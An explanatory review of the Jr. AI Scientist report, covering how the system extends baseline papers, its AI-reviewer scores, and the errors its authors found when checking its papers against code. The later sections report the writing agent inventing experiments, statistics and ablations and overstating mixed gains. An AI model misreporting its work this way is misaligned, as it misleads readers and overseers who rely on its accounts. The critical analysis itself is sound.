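# Jr. AI Scientist and its risk report

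## What is Jr. AI Scientist, and how does it produce a paper?

Jr. AI Scientist is a software system that takes one published machine-learning paper and its code, looks for a way to improve the method, and writes a new paper about the result. Atsuyuki Miyai, Mashiro Toyooka and three colleagues at the University of Tokyo built it. They released their report on it as a preprint in November 2025, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in February 2026. Jr. AI Scientist is one of a group of programs called AI scientist systems, which carry research from an idea through experiments to a finished paper with little human help. The paper it starts from is called the baseline paper, and the method in that paper is the baseline. The new paper, which describes the system's modification of the baseline, is called an extension paper.

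In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) wanted to find out how good a paper such a system could produce and to report the failures they encountered while building it.

### Why the team copied a student's first project

The system builds on two earlier ones by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a small code template, such as one that trains a tiny model on the works of Shakespeare in a few minutes, and let it explore any direction from there. The program brainstormed ideas, discarded those too close to existing work, edited the template, ran up to five rounds of experiments and wrote up the results, for less than $15 a paper.

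Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) dropped the template in *The AI Scientist-v2*. Their program writes its own code and explores many variants of an experiment in parallel, as branches of a tree. They sent three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave one paper an average score of 6.33. The organisers would probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned, because a machine had written it. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the team (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

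*AI-Researcher*, by Tang, Xia and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, instead describes a system that starts from 15 to 20 reference papers and divides the work among several specialised agents.

Miyai and colleagues blame the weak papers of these systems on two things. The ambition to automate all of science gives a program nothing definite to aim at, so its findings tend to look undirected. And the experiments ran on small pieces of code, often a single file, with little of scientific value to find in them. (The second complaint fits AI-Researcher less well, since the team's own comparison lists it as handling multiple files.)

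Jr. AI Scientist is modeled on how a student starts research after joining a laboratory. A mentor gives the student a key paper, and the student identifies its weaknesses, thinks of an improvement, builds it on the existing code, tests it and writes it up. Improving a known method is good training, and it is also an ordinary research goal in many fields.

Jr. AI Scientist starts from human-written code, as the first AI Scientist did. Yamada and colleagues had presented the removal of that code as a main advance of their second version. Miyai and colleagues restored it because software still often fails to reproduce a paper's results from the paper alone. The first system started from a toy experiment in 2024, while Jr. AI Scientist starts from a real research codebase, the text of the paper and its LaTeX source (the files used to typeset it). The narrower task is easier to score, since success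 means a better number on a known test. It also leaves people to choose a worthwhile question.

### The three baseline papers

The team picked baseline papers by two criteria. The original authors had to give permission, because the team worried that using AI to speed up research might confuse a field. The experiments also had to need few GPU hours, so that a university laboratory could run them. Three papers met both criteria. Miyai and Kiyoharu Aizawa, another member of the team, co-wrote two of them, so permission for those two came at least partly from inside the team. This overlap was also useful, because people who invented a method are well placed to notice when a machine misdescribes it.

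The two in-house baselines concern out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model is meant to know. A classifier for a thousand kinds of object will still put one of its thousand labels on a picture of something else, and an OOD detector should catch this. It does so by giving each image a score, higher for images that seem to belong to a known class. Researchers usually judge the scores by two numbers:

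- AUROC is the chance that a random image from the known classes scores higher than a random image from outside them. By the interpretation in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.
- FPR95 is an error rate at one particular setting. One sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known-class images, and then measures what share of the outside images it wrongly accepts as well, following the definition in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). Lower is better. At an FPR95 of 35%, 35 of every 100 foreign images pass as familiar.

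Both methods rely on CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers in such a way that a picture and a fitting description end up close together. An existing method called MCM compares an image with a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for every known class, converts the similarities into shares that add up to one, and takes the largest share as its confidence that the image is familiar. This goes wrong when a picture contains several objects, because the foreign ones dilute the summary of the whole image. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, therefore repeat the comparison for each small region of the image and add the best regional score:

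$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}} = S_{\text{MCM}} + \lambda\, S_{\text{L-MCM}}$$

Here $S_{\text{L-MCM}}$ is the highest score that any region reaches for any class, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the regions get. The method needs no training, only the class names. With ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, as the known data, it lowered the average FPR95 from 42.74% to 35.25% and raised AUROC from 90.77% to 91.51%.

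LoCoOp is for the case where a few labelled pictures per class are available, from one to sixteen. It leaves CLIP itself alone and trains only the wording around the class name, as a string of adjustable numbers in place of "a photo of a". Trained this way, the wording tends to soak up the background of the pictures along with the object. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, turn the background into a training signal. If the correct class is not among CLIP's top 200 guesses for a region, the method treats that region as irrelevant, and an extra term in the training objective makes the guesses there as uncertain as possible:

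$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{coop}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ood}}$$

The first term rewards correct classification of the whole image. The second is the negative entropy of the predictions for irrelevant regions, so minimising it spreads those predictions out. With sixteen images per class and the GL-MCM score, LoCoOp reached an AUROC of 93.52% and an FPR95 of 28.66%, averaged over three runs.

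The third baseline comes from outside the team and deals with text. Min-K%++, which ICLR accepted as a spotlight paper in 2025, is a method for telling whether a language model had a given text in its training data. A language model handles text as tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An older method, Min-K%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages over the least probable tokens of a text, with the lowest 20% working best. If even those are fairly probable, the model has likely met the text before. Min-K%++ first puts each token on a common scale. In the notation of *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026), the score of token $x_t$ after the preceding text $x_{<t}$ is

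$$\frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu_{x_{<t}}}{\sigma_{x_{<t}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point. A rare word in a place where almost anything could follow then counts for less than a rare word where the model expected something definite. To test such methods, researchers need texts whose status they know. One common test set, WikiMIA, sorts Wikipedia pages about events into seen and unseen by their dates, according to *Gap-K%* (2026).

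### From a list of weaknesses to an idea

Before a run, a person collects the baseline paper's PDF, LaTeX source and code. They then make small changes to the code so that `baseline.py` runs the experiment and `plot.py` plots the results, a convention that comes from the first AI Scientist.

The system then gives the text of the paper to a language model, such as OpenAI's o4-mini, and prompts it to list the paper's limitations. The model uses the paper and this list to propose research ideas. To check whether an idea is new, the system searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, for papers that cite the baseline and papers with similar concepts. If the search finds a close match, the model refines the idea. Otherwise, it explains how the idea differs from earlier work.

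One of the extension papers on LoCoOp, for example, lists three limitations of the baseline: the top-200 rule is a rule of thumb, the settings stay fixed throughout training, and nothing in the method represents the background explicitly. It proposes "Nuisance-Prompt Tuning", which adds another trainable piece of wording to match backgrounds and changes its weight during training. This is the kind of idea a student might propose, because it keeps the baseline's view of the problem and replaces an indirect fix with a direct one.

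### Three stages of experiments

A coding agent, meaning a language model that reads and edits files over many steps, turns the idea into a program. The team used Claude Code, version 1.0.24, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The agent may read and write any file in its working directory and use harmless commands that list or search files, but it may not run Python or execute anything else. When it has finished a script, usually within a limit of 30 turns, the surrounding system automatically runs the script and collects the output. The results therefore come from programs that actually ran, and the agent debugs using only the output and error messages that the system passes back.

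Stage 1 aims to produce a basic working version of the idea. Four attempts run in parallel, each with its own copy of the baseline code. The agent writes a file called `proposed_method.py` in each one. If running that file produces a file of results, the system labels the code "non-buggy", though the code may still compute the wrong thing. If all four attempts fail, the system starts new ones or sends the broken code back to the agent with its error messages. The team set this stage to 12 iterations, and the first successful attempt moves to the next stage.

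In Stage 2, the agent tries to improve the method over up to 50 iterations. Each trial starts from either the Stage 1 code or the best version so far, chosen at random by the system. The agent proposes and makes a change, and the system runs the new script. The stage ends as soon as a version runs without errors and scores higher than the baseline, and that version becomes the paper's method. In the team's diagram of the process, the baseline scores 91%, attempts score 85% or higher, and one beats the baseline with 93%.

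In Stage 3, the system runs ablation studies, which remove or change one part of a method to see what that part contributes. The coding agent first describes the winning method, and a language model uses the description to suggest ablations. Some vary a numerical setting and others remove a component. The agent writes the scripts for these experiments, and the stage continues until there are enough results to fill a paper.

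The journal version of the report describes this process as validating hypotheses "through rigorous experimentation". A revised wording, in which the system experiments until it achieves improvements, is more exact. Rigorous experimentation suggests a test that could support or refute the hypothesis, but Stage 2 searches until a method beats the baseline, and a method that never does so doesn't reach Stage 3. In AI Scientist-v2, by contrast, the main research stage ends when the computing budget runs out, whatever the result, and the paper that passed workshop review reported that its idea had not worked.

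A search of this kind can also succeed by luck. Suppose, for illustration, that none of the changes help, but each trial still has a 5% chance of beating the baseline through random variation. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. LoCoOp involves training, so its scores vary from run to run. GL-MCM and Min-K%++ involve no training, so the more likely problem with them is a variant that happens to suit the particular test sets. The usual protection against run-to-run luck is to repeat the winning experiment. Yamada and colleagues' system reruns the best experiments at the end of every stage with different random seeds and reports the mean and spread. The three stages of Jr. AI Scientist include no such step.

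A new method can beat the baseline in Stage 2 without beating the best published result of the baseline paper. The abstract of the Nuisance-Prompt paper reports an AUROC of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 42.0% for LoCoOp, compared with 93.0% and 31.5% for the new method. Both LoCoOp figures are worse than any LoCoOp average in the main comparison that Miyai and colleagues published in 2023, even the averages for a single training image per class. The new method's scores also fall short of the original's best. The abstract doesn't give the number of training images per class, so the set-ups may well differ.

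### Writing the paper

The same coding agent also writes the paper. It receives a conference template, a file of instructions for structuring each section, the baseline's LaTeX source and code, the Stage 2 code, and summaries of the results from every stage. The system also automatically converts the ablation results into finished tables, which Miyai and colleagues report greatly reduced copying errors. It doesn't do this for the main comparison with the baseline, so the agent takes those numbers from the summaries itself.

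The system first gathers references from Semantic Scholar and from the baseline paper's bibliography, because the search alone found too few. Next, the agent writes the method section, using the baseline's LaTeX source to understand the old method and the Stage 2 code to understand the new one. The team had at first generated the whole paper in one go, following AI Scientist-v2, but this made the method section worse. Writing that section first gives the agent an accurate description to use in the others. The agent then outlines the paper, an idea the team took from AI-Researcher, and writes the full draft. Afterwards, it rewrites the related-work section using the baseline's as a model, and compares its citations with the baseline's to add missing ones and remove unsuitable ones.

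The draft then goes through three rounds of what the team calls reflection. In each round, the agent criticises the draft's logic, including whether the text matches the results, and revises it. It also corrects formatting errors. A model that can read images looks for figures that add little, and the agent removes them or moves them to the appendix. Finally, AI reviewers, which are language models that comment on and score papers, assess the draft using the review form of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and the agent revises it in response. These reviewers come from the two AI Scientist systems and run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team later used a different reviewer model, DeepReviewer, to compare finished papers across systems.

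The last step is adjusting the paper's length. AI Scientist-v2 shortened an overlong paper in a single pass and often cut far too much. Jr. AI Scientist trims a little at a time, and its papers end up within a page of the eight-page target.

### Cost and the human share of the work

Claude Code uses the most resources of any agent in the pipeline. The team paid $200 a month for a subscription, which allows two experiments to run at once within its usage limit. GPUs were a separate cost, which stayed small because the team chose lightweight baselines.

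People did the following:

- They chose the baseline papers and obtained permission from the authors.
- They collected each paper's source files and adapted its code to run from a single entry point.
- They supplied the instruction file and the conference template, which stay the same for every paper.
- They filtered some of the ideas.
- They picked the best of the finished papers. An author who knew the baseline well examined the text, results and code of six generated papers and selected those of the highest quality. Three papers accompany the report.

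Given this list, Miyai and colleagues' statement that "humans were involved only in verifying the outputs" is too strong. It is roughly true of the steps between a settled idea and a finished PDF, where the software writes all the code for the new method and all the text. They openly describe preparing the baselines as the mentor's part of the work, but humans also picked the best papers, which goes beyond verifying them.

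The Sakana team also filtered outputs by hand at each stage before its workshop submission. Lu and colleagues argue that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same papers, but among others and at a higher total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that a machine wrote the papers, but it doesn't make them typical. Miyai and colleagues defend their own selection as common practice, since other teams' public papers are often hand-picked too. A single run of Jr. AI Scientist is likely to produce a worse paper than the three on show.

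## How did its papers score with AI reviewers?

DeepReviewer, an AI reviewing model, gave three Jr. AI Scientist papers a higher average score than papers from five other AI scientist systems. Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required AI authorship and used AI reviewers, rejected all three papers that Miyai and colleagues submitted. Those were different papers, produced by an earlier version of the system.

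### How DeepReviewer rates a paper

DeepReviewer, a language model with 14 billion parameters, reads a paper and returns written comments, a rating from 1 to 10, and marks from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation and contribution. In *DeepReview*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 13,378 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025, along with their human reviews. Reviews often leave out the reasoning behind a verdict, so the team had other language models write out the missing steps: checking the paper's novelty against related literature, turning the reviewers' criticisms into concrete suggestions, and looking for evidence in the paper for each comment. In its most thorough mode, DeepReviewer works through all these steps before rating the paper.

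DeepReviewer's ratings follow human ones only loosely. On ICLR papers kept out of its training data, they differed from the human average by about 0.9 points. Their rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.36 for the 2024 papers and 0.40 for the 2025 papers. Shown two papers, DeepReviewer picked the one people had rated higher 62% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. It predicted 69% of the 2025 accept-or-reject decisions correctly, but rejecting every paper would have been equally accurate, because only 31% were accepted.

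Human reviewers disagree too. At NeurIPS in 2021, two independent committees scored the same papers, and their average scores correlated at about 0.58 (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). DeepReviewer falls short of that level of agreement, and a single rating from it is weak evidence of a paper's quality. An average over many papers would be more informative, but most of the averages below cover very few.

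### The comparison with other systems

Miyai and colleagues compared their three selected papers with public papers from five systems: the two versions of The AI Scientist, AI-Researcher, Intology's Zochi, and CycleResearcher, which was trained with feedback from an AI reviewer. *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) had reported a similar comparison in September 2025. It used the same reviewer, the same five systems and the same number of papers from each, so the papers were probably the same as well. Like Jr. AI Scientist, the DeepScientist system starts from a published method and tries to beat it.

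| System | Papers | Mean rating, Miyai and colleagues | Mean rating, Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 5 | – | 5.90 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | 3 | 5.75 | – |
| Zochi | 2 | 4.50 | 4.63 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| AI Scientist | 10 | 3.30 | 3.35 |
| AI-Researcher | 7 | 3.25 | 2.57 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.33 |

The three Jr. AI Scientist papers scored 6, 5 and 6.25. Even the lowest score is higher than the average Miyai and colleagues list for any rival system. The average lead over Zochi, 1.25 points, is the least certain because it compares three papers with only two and equals the gap between Jr. AI Scientist's own best and worst papers. The lead over the first AI Scientist is almost twice as large and is based on ten of that system's papers.

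The two columns also show roughly how much the averages vary between evaluations. The five rivals rank in the same order in both, but AI-Researcher's average differs by 0.68. That is much larger than the 0.15 gap between DeepScientist (5.90) and Jr. AI Scientist (5.75), so the table gives no reason to rank one above the other. DeepScientist had more resources, with over 20,000 GPU hours and three human experts who checked its outputs and removed hallucinations. Some of its authors also built DeepReviewer, a conflict of interest that Miyai and colleagues don't have.

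Weng and colleagues also gave DeepScientist's five papers to three human reviewers, two of whom had reviewed for ICLR. The human average was 5.00, 0.9 below DeepReviewer's. If the same gap applied to Jr. AI Scientist's three papers, human reviewers would give them about 4.85, slightly below the 5.08 average that Weng and colleagues report for ICLR 2025 submissions. Five papers on other subjects are a weak basis for this correction, but they are a reason not to read Jr. AI Scientist's 5.75 from DeepReviewer as "better than the average human submission".

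The rankings of two rivals also raise doubts about what DeepReviewer scores highly. CycleResearcher comes second among the five, above systems that ran real experiments, although it writes papers around simulated ones, as *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes. AI Scientist-v2 comes last, although one of its papers averaged 6.33 with human reviewers at an ICLR workshop. Its three papers in the table are probably the three that the Sakana team sent to that workshop. The workshop asked for short reports of negative results, which DeepReviewer may score low because it was trained on main-conference papers.

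### The effect of choosing the best papers

For each baseline, an author picked one of six generated papers, so the three papers are not a random sample. The average for all 18 is 5.30, which puts the average for the 15 left out at about 5.2. The selection therefore raised the average score by a little under half a point.

After this correction, Jr. AI Scientist still leads with an average of 5.30, which is 0.8 points ahead of Zochi and about 1.4 ahead of CycleResearcher. Selection probably raises the rivals' averages too, as Weng and colleagues warn. Because the 5.30 average covers all 18 papers, its lead over the rivals' public papers is better evidence for Jr. AI Scientist than the headline figure of 5.75. However, it leaves out ideas that never beat the baseline, because the system writes no papers about them.

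The author didn't choose papers by rating alone. DeepReviewer gave two of the unused LoCoOp papers 6.25 and 6.50, higher than the chosen one, but they contained more hallucinations.

### Other reasons for the lead

Jr. AI Scientist revises its drafts using AI reviews that follow the NeurIPS form, which covers much the same qualities as the ICLR reviews used to train DeepReviewer. The system has therefore already adjusted its papers to similar criteria before DeepReviewer scores them. This can't fully explain their higher scores, since CycleResearcher also learned from automated reviews and reached only 3.92.

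The starting material probably matters more. Jr. AI Scientist has a good human paper and its code to build on, which neither version of The AI Scientist had, so some of its extra points may be due to the baseline papers. The system is designed to work from a strong paper, so this advantage isn't unfair, but it does mean that the systems were scored on different tasks.

Jr. AI Scientist also used a newer language model, Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, while the first AI Scientist's public papers came from 2024 models. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released between 2023 and 2025, and their own automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers from newer models. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Separating the pipeline's effect from the model's would require running the older systems with Claude Sonnet 4 or giving all the systems the same baseline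 papers.

### The Agents4Science submissions

Agents4Science took place online on October 22, 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the review procedure. The organisers received 253 complete submissions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 review each one. Scores ran from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), according to Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page. Each of the 79 papers that averaged 4.0 or more then went to a human expert for review, and the organisers accepted 48 papers.

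The three submissions from Jr. AI Scientist received these scores:

| Baseline | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 3, 5, 3 | 3.67 |
| GL-MCM | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |
| Min-K%++ | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

All three Jr. AI Scientist papers averaged below 4.0, so they were eliminated in the AI review round. Their nine scores average 3.11, close to the conference-wide average of 3.18. Across all submissions, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23.

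These reviewers were no more precise than DeepReviewer. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48. On the papers that also went to a human expert, GPT-5 differed from the expert by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73. Bianchi and colleagues found several flattering reviews from Gemini, including one that called a paper "technically flawless" although the human reviewer suspected its results were cherry-picked. Given these disagreements, the single 5 for the LoCoOp paper is weak evidence that it was better than the other two.

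Jr. AI Scientist's design exposes its papers to two predictable criticisms. The system looks for an improvement over one baseline, so it doesn't have to beat other recent methods, and a change to a known method is usually only modestly novel. Better writing would do little to fix either problem. Human reviewers' overall ratings of papers from FARS, an automated research system built by the company Analemma, correlated much more strongly with their scores for contribution (0.74) than with their scores for presentation (0.45).

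Miyai and colleagues point out that most of the accepted papers had human help, whereas an autonomous system produced theirs. The organisers' figures support this. Authors had to declare how much of the work AI did in each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data and writing. Papers with at least 95% AI work in every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, so about 85% of accepted papers had more than 5% human work in at least one stage.

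The acceptance rate was roughly 12% for the fully AI-driven papers (about seven accepted) and 21% for the rest. Papers for which AI did more than half of the work in every stage made up 55.3% of accepted papers and 56.7% of submissions, so the disadvantage seems to fall on papers with almost no human contribution. These figures rely on what authors said about their own work, and the difference in acceptance rates may exist because teams that put in more effort had better projects.

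One accepted paper came from a system with some similarities to Jr. AI Scientist. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes that system, six agents built with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, and its attempts at four research ideas. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth became a paper on detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training, which passed both the AI and the human review. People helped choose the ideas there too, since the team asked researchers who had written earlier papers which ideas were feasible.

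### The claim to be the most capable system

In their November 2025 preprint, Miyai and colleagues present Jr. AI Scientist as the most capable autonomous AI scientist, based mainly on the DeepReviewer comparison. Even then, the claim depended on what counts as autonomous, because DeepScientist had reported an equally good score about five weeks earlier, with human experts checking its work.

The AI Scientist has the better result with human reviewers. Lu and colleagues report in *Nature* (March 2026) that a workshop paper from its second version earned scores of 6, 7 and 6. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which. The workshop's standard was low, since it accepted 70% of its papers while the main ICLR conference accepted 32%, and the other two AI-written submissions didn't meet it. Agents4Science accepted 19% of its complete submissions, so Jr. AI Scientist's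 three rejections there don't make it the weaker system. The paper that passed the workshop's review also reported a negative result, and Jr. AI Scientist never writes up negative results.

Later benchmarks that ran several systems side by side left out Jr. AI Scientist, so they don't show how its papers compare. *MLReplicate* (2026) tested six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, AI-Researcher and CycleResearcher. None averaged above 2 out of 4 in automated review, and AI Scientist-v2 had no paper accepted. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, gave four older systems the same 15 research proposals and compared the results with papers by FARS. On a scale of 1 to 5, FARS averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, depending on the AI reviewer, and the others between 1.00 and 1.87. The test favoured FARS because it had written the proposals. The two versions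 of The AI Scientist were further disadvantaged because a language model merged three of their papers into one for each proposal.

The reviewers in that study were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini and Claude ranked the papers very similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, while GPT-5.4's correlation with either of them was only about 0.32. Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat the 0.91 correlation as validation of automated reviewing, but two models can also agree because they miss the same flaws, and the study had no human ratings to rule this out.

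FARS came first in the ranking by AI reviewers, but human reviewers rated its papers poorly. Its makers published all 166 papers from one long run and recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews of 140 of them. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. Sixteen papers averaged at least 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviewers, only two reached the threshold. A system can therefore lead a ranking by AI reviewers even if people would reject nearly all its papers. No comparable panel of outside human reviewers has rated the papers of Jr. AI Scientist.

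A system whose task is to improve a known method can also be tested more directly than by asking a reviewer. *Scientist World* (2026) turns published papers into environments in which an AI system tries to beat the original method. To build each environment, it reproduces the paper's result, defines progress in a way meant to exclude shortcuts, and has independent agents verify the set-up. The score is the size of the improvement over the human researchers' method, so good writing alone does not raise it.

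## What did the authors find when they checked the papers against the code?

All three selected papers cited real work and described methods that did run, but each also made false statements about its own method or experiments. DeepReviewer was unlikely to catch these errors because it rates a paper from its text alone. Miyai and colleagues compared the unedited papers with the code and results. An appendix to the preprint version of their report reproduces the papers with the team's notes in the margins.

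### What held up

The team found no invented references and no methods that leaked test data. Leakage would have made the scores worthless. An OOD detector leaks test data if, for example, it trains on the same foreign images it later has to recognise. It would then score well on the test but might fail on other foreign images.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for leakage in two other systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist-v2. They invented a puzzle that could not have been in any language model's training data, in which a program must work out the hidden rule that sorts strings of coloured shapes into "accept" and "reject". They flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. With 20% flipped, a program that has learned the rule perfectly scores only about 80%, so a higher score would suggest that the test labels had leaked.

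Neither system accessed the test data in this way, but both used test scores to decide which experiments to report, and favoured high test scores even when the training or validation results were weak. Jr. AI Scientist has a similar weakness because it keeps a method if it beats the baseline on the test data. Part of a method's gain can come from this kind of selection even when there is no leakage.

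Miyai and colleagues did find four kinds of problems: citations of real but irrelevant papers, unclear descriptions of methods, overstated readings of results, and accounts of additional experiments that were never run. The invented experiments are the worst, because a reader can look up a citation or compare a claim with a table but can't tell from the text that an experiment didn't happen.

### Nuisance-Prompt Tuning

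The extension of LoCoOp adds a separate trainable prompt for image backgrounds and changes its weight on a schedule during training. The paper reports an AUROC 2.1 points higher than LoCoOp's and an FPR95 10.5 points lower.

The paper reports these figures as results from three random seeds (training runs with different random starting points), with p-values and confidence intervals, but the experiment ran only once. A p-value for the difference between two training methods depends on how much the results vary from run to run, which can't be measured from a single run, so the reported statistics were not based on data.

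The paper also gives the number of training images per class as 16, while the authors' note says one. The published LoCoOp results support the note:

| Method | Training images per class | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp, as run for the extension paper | 16 in the paper, 1 in the authors' note | 90.9% | 42.0% |
| Nuisance-Prompt Tuning | 16 in the paper, 1 in the authors' note | 93.0% | 31.5% |
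| Published LoCoOp, MCM score | 1 | 91.53% | 40.17% |
| Published LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 1 | 92.14% | 33.52% |
| Published LoCoOp, MCM score | 16 | 92.69% | 33.98% |
| Published LoCoOp, GL-MCM score | 16 | 93.52% | 28.66% |

An FPR95 of 42.0% is eight points worse than the weaker of the published 16-image results, but within two points of a published one-image result. The new method falls short of LoCoOp's best published scores, but those used 16 images per class. It beats LoCoOp with one image per class by 2.0 points of FPR95 and 0.9 points of AUROC. The error therefore made the result look worse to readers who knew the literature, and would have misled anyone who tried to reproduce it.

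Both false details match the experiments Miyai and colleagues reported in the LoCoOp paper, and the writing agent had access to that paper's source.

The lack of repeat runs matters more with so little training data. The training set has only 1,000 images, one for each ImageNet class, and a different choice of images could produce a noticeably better or worse detector. The 10.5-point gain is large enough that it may well hold up in repeat runs.

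The same paper describes an ablation that removes the schedule, but the code reverses the schedule instead. Removing it would mean holding the weight constant, and comparing that with the full method would show whether changing the weight helps. Reversing it only shows whether one direction of change is better than the other, so the experiment can't rule out that a constant weight would do as well as either.

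### Entropy-Weighted Local Concept Matching

The extension of GL-MCM weights the evidence from each region of a picture by entropy, so that regions with a clear match can count for more. Entropy here measures how evenly CLIP spreads its guesses over the classes.

The idea addresses a weakness in the method, because many of the regions are misleading. When Miyai and colleagues tested the regional score alone, it reached an AUROC of 73.73%, compared with 90.77% for the whole-image score alone. The regions help as a supplement to the whole-image score, and a good rule for ignoring the misleading ones could improve the method.

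In the extension paper, average AUROC rises from 91.3% to 91.9% and FPR95 falls from 35.0% to 29.8%. The baseline figures are close to the published ones (91.51% and 35.25%), so the system doesn't seem to have weakened GL-MCM to make its own method look better.

The paper describes the gains as consistent, but they were mixed. On SUN, a collection of photographs of scenes, AUROC fell from 93.1% to 91.5%. If the average covers the same four test sets as the original, the other three must have gained an average of about 1.3 points to lift it by 0.6. GL-MCM, the human-written paper, had a similar result, with a lower AUROC on one of the four sets, a set of textures, but it named the exception and discussed it.

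Two other faults are harder to spot. The paper draws a finding from "removing" a component that the code never used. The removal left the program unchanged, so the comparison can't show whether the component would help. The paper also includes a whole subsection that isn't based on any experiment.

The AUROC gain of 0.6 points is also small, about what someone could get by adjusting one setting in GL-MCM, the old method. The LoCoOp paper reports 90.83% for GL-MCM, with the regional score at full weight. The later GL-MCM paper reports 91.51%, with that weight halved for ImageNet. The change in weight probably accounts for most of the 0.7-point difference, since the figures for plain MCM barely differ between the two papers.

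### The extension of Min-K%++

The third paper modifies Min-K%++, the method for detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. According to its title, the paper performs a multi-scale analysis, which would mean examining a text's token scores over stretches of different lengths.

The paper reports AUROC gains of 0.6 to 1.6 points, but the multi-scale analysis was never switched on. The gains, if they are real, came from something else in the modified method. The paper therefore offers no evidence for the multi-scale analysis, which is probably where someone building on the paper would start.

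For comparison, *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* reports that the original Min-K% beat the best earlier method by 7.4% in the same measure on WikiMIA. A gain of one point can be real, but confirming it takes a large test set. Suppose a test contains 250 seen and 250 unseen texts, and a method's AUROC is 70%. By a standard approximation, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to the choice of texts) is about 2.3 points. Comparing two methods on the same texts cancels much of this error. If their results have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is about one point, which is still as large as most of the gains in question.

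### Is the GL-MCM gain real?

The individual figures behind the averages give a reason to doubt the drop in FPR95 from 35.0% to 29.8%, though it looks much more solid than the half-point gain in AUROC. The argument that follows is inferred from the printed numbers and is not a finding of Miyai and colleagues.

The system seems to have tested GL-MCM on 500 foreign images per test set and the new method on only 100. FPR95 is a share of images, so it can only move in steps of 0.2 points with 500 images and one point with 100. GL-MCM's FPR95 figures on the individual test sets are all multiples of 0.2 points, and the new method's are all whole points. The original GL-MCM results include figures such as 17.42% and 37.62%, which fit neither pattern.

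The evidence for the sample of 100 is stronger. Four figures with one decimal place would all be whole numbers by chance about once in 10,000 cases, but would all be multiples of 0.2 about once in 16. An average of 29.8% also fits, because four whole numbers can average 29.75%, which rounds to 29.8%. The writing agent could also have produced this pattern by rounding the figures.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for judging such a gap. For a share $p$ measured on $n$ independent items, the standard error is

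$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the new method, with $p = 0.298$ and $n = 100$, this gives 4.6 points on one test set. Averaging over four sets of equal size halves it to 2.3. For GL-MCM, with $p = 0.35$ and $n = 500$, it is 2.1 points on one set and 1.1 on the average. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} = \sqrt{2.3^2 + 1.1^2} \approx 2.5$$

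This calculation treats all four sets as equally hard. They aren't, and using the separate rates lowers the result slightly, to about 2.4 points.

The 5.2-point gap is thus about 2.2 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 9.9 points. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives 1.96 standard errors as the conventional threshold and treats five as beyond doubt. The new method is therefore probably better, but the improvement could be as small as trivial or as large as nearly twice the reported size.

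Some overlap between the samples would help a little. Miller recommends comparing methods item by item on the same test, because the same items tend to be hard for both and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the 100 images were among the 500, even a very high correlation between the methods would only lower the standard error to about 2 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small sample. Running both methods on the same 500 images would lower it to about one point with a correlation of 0.5. GL-MCM needs no training, so this experiment would have taken little compute.

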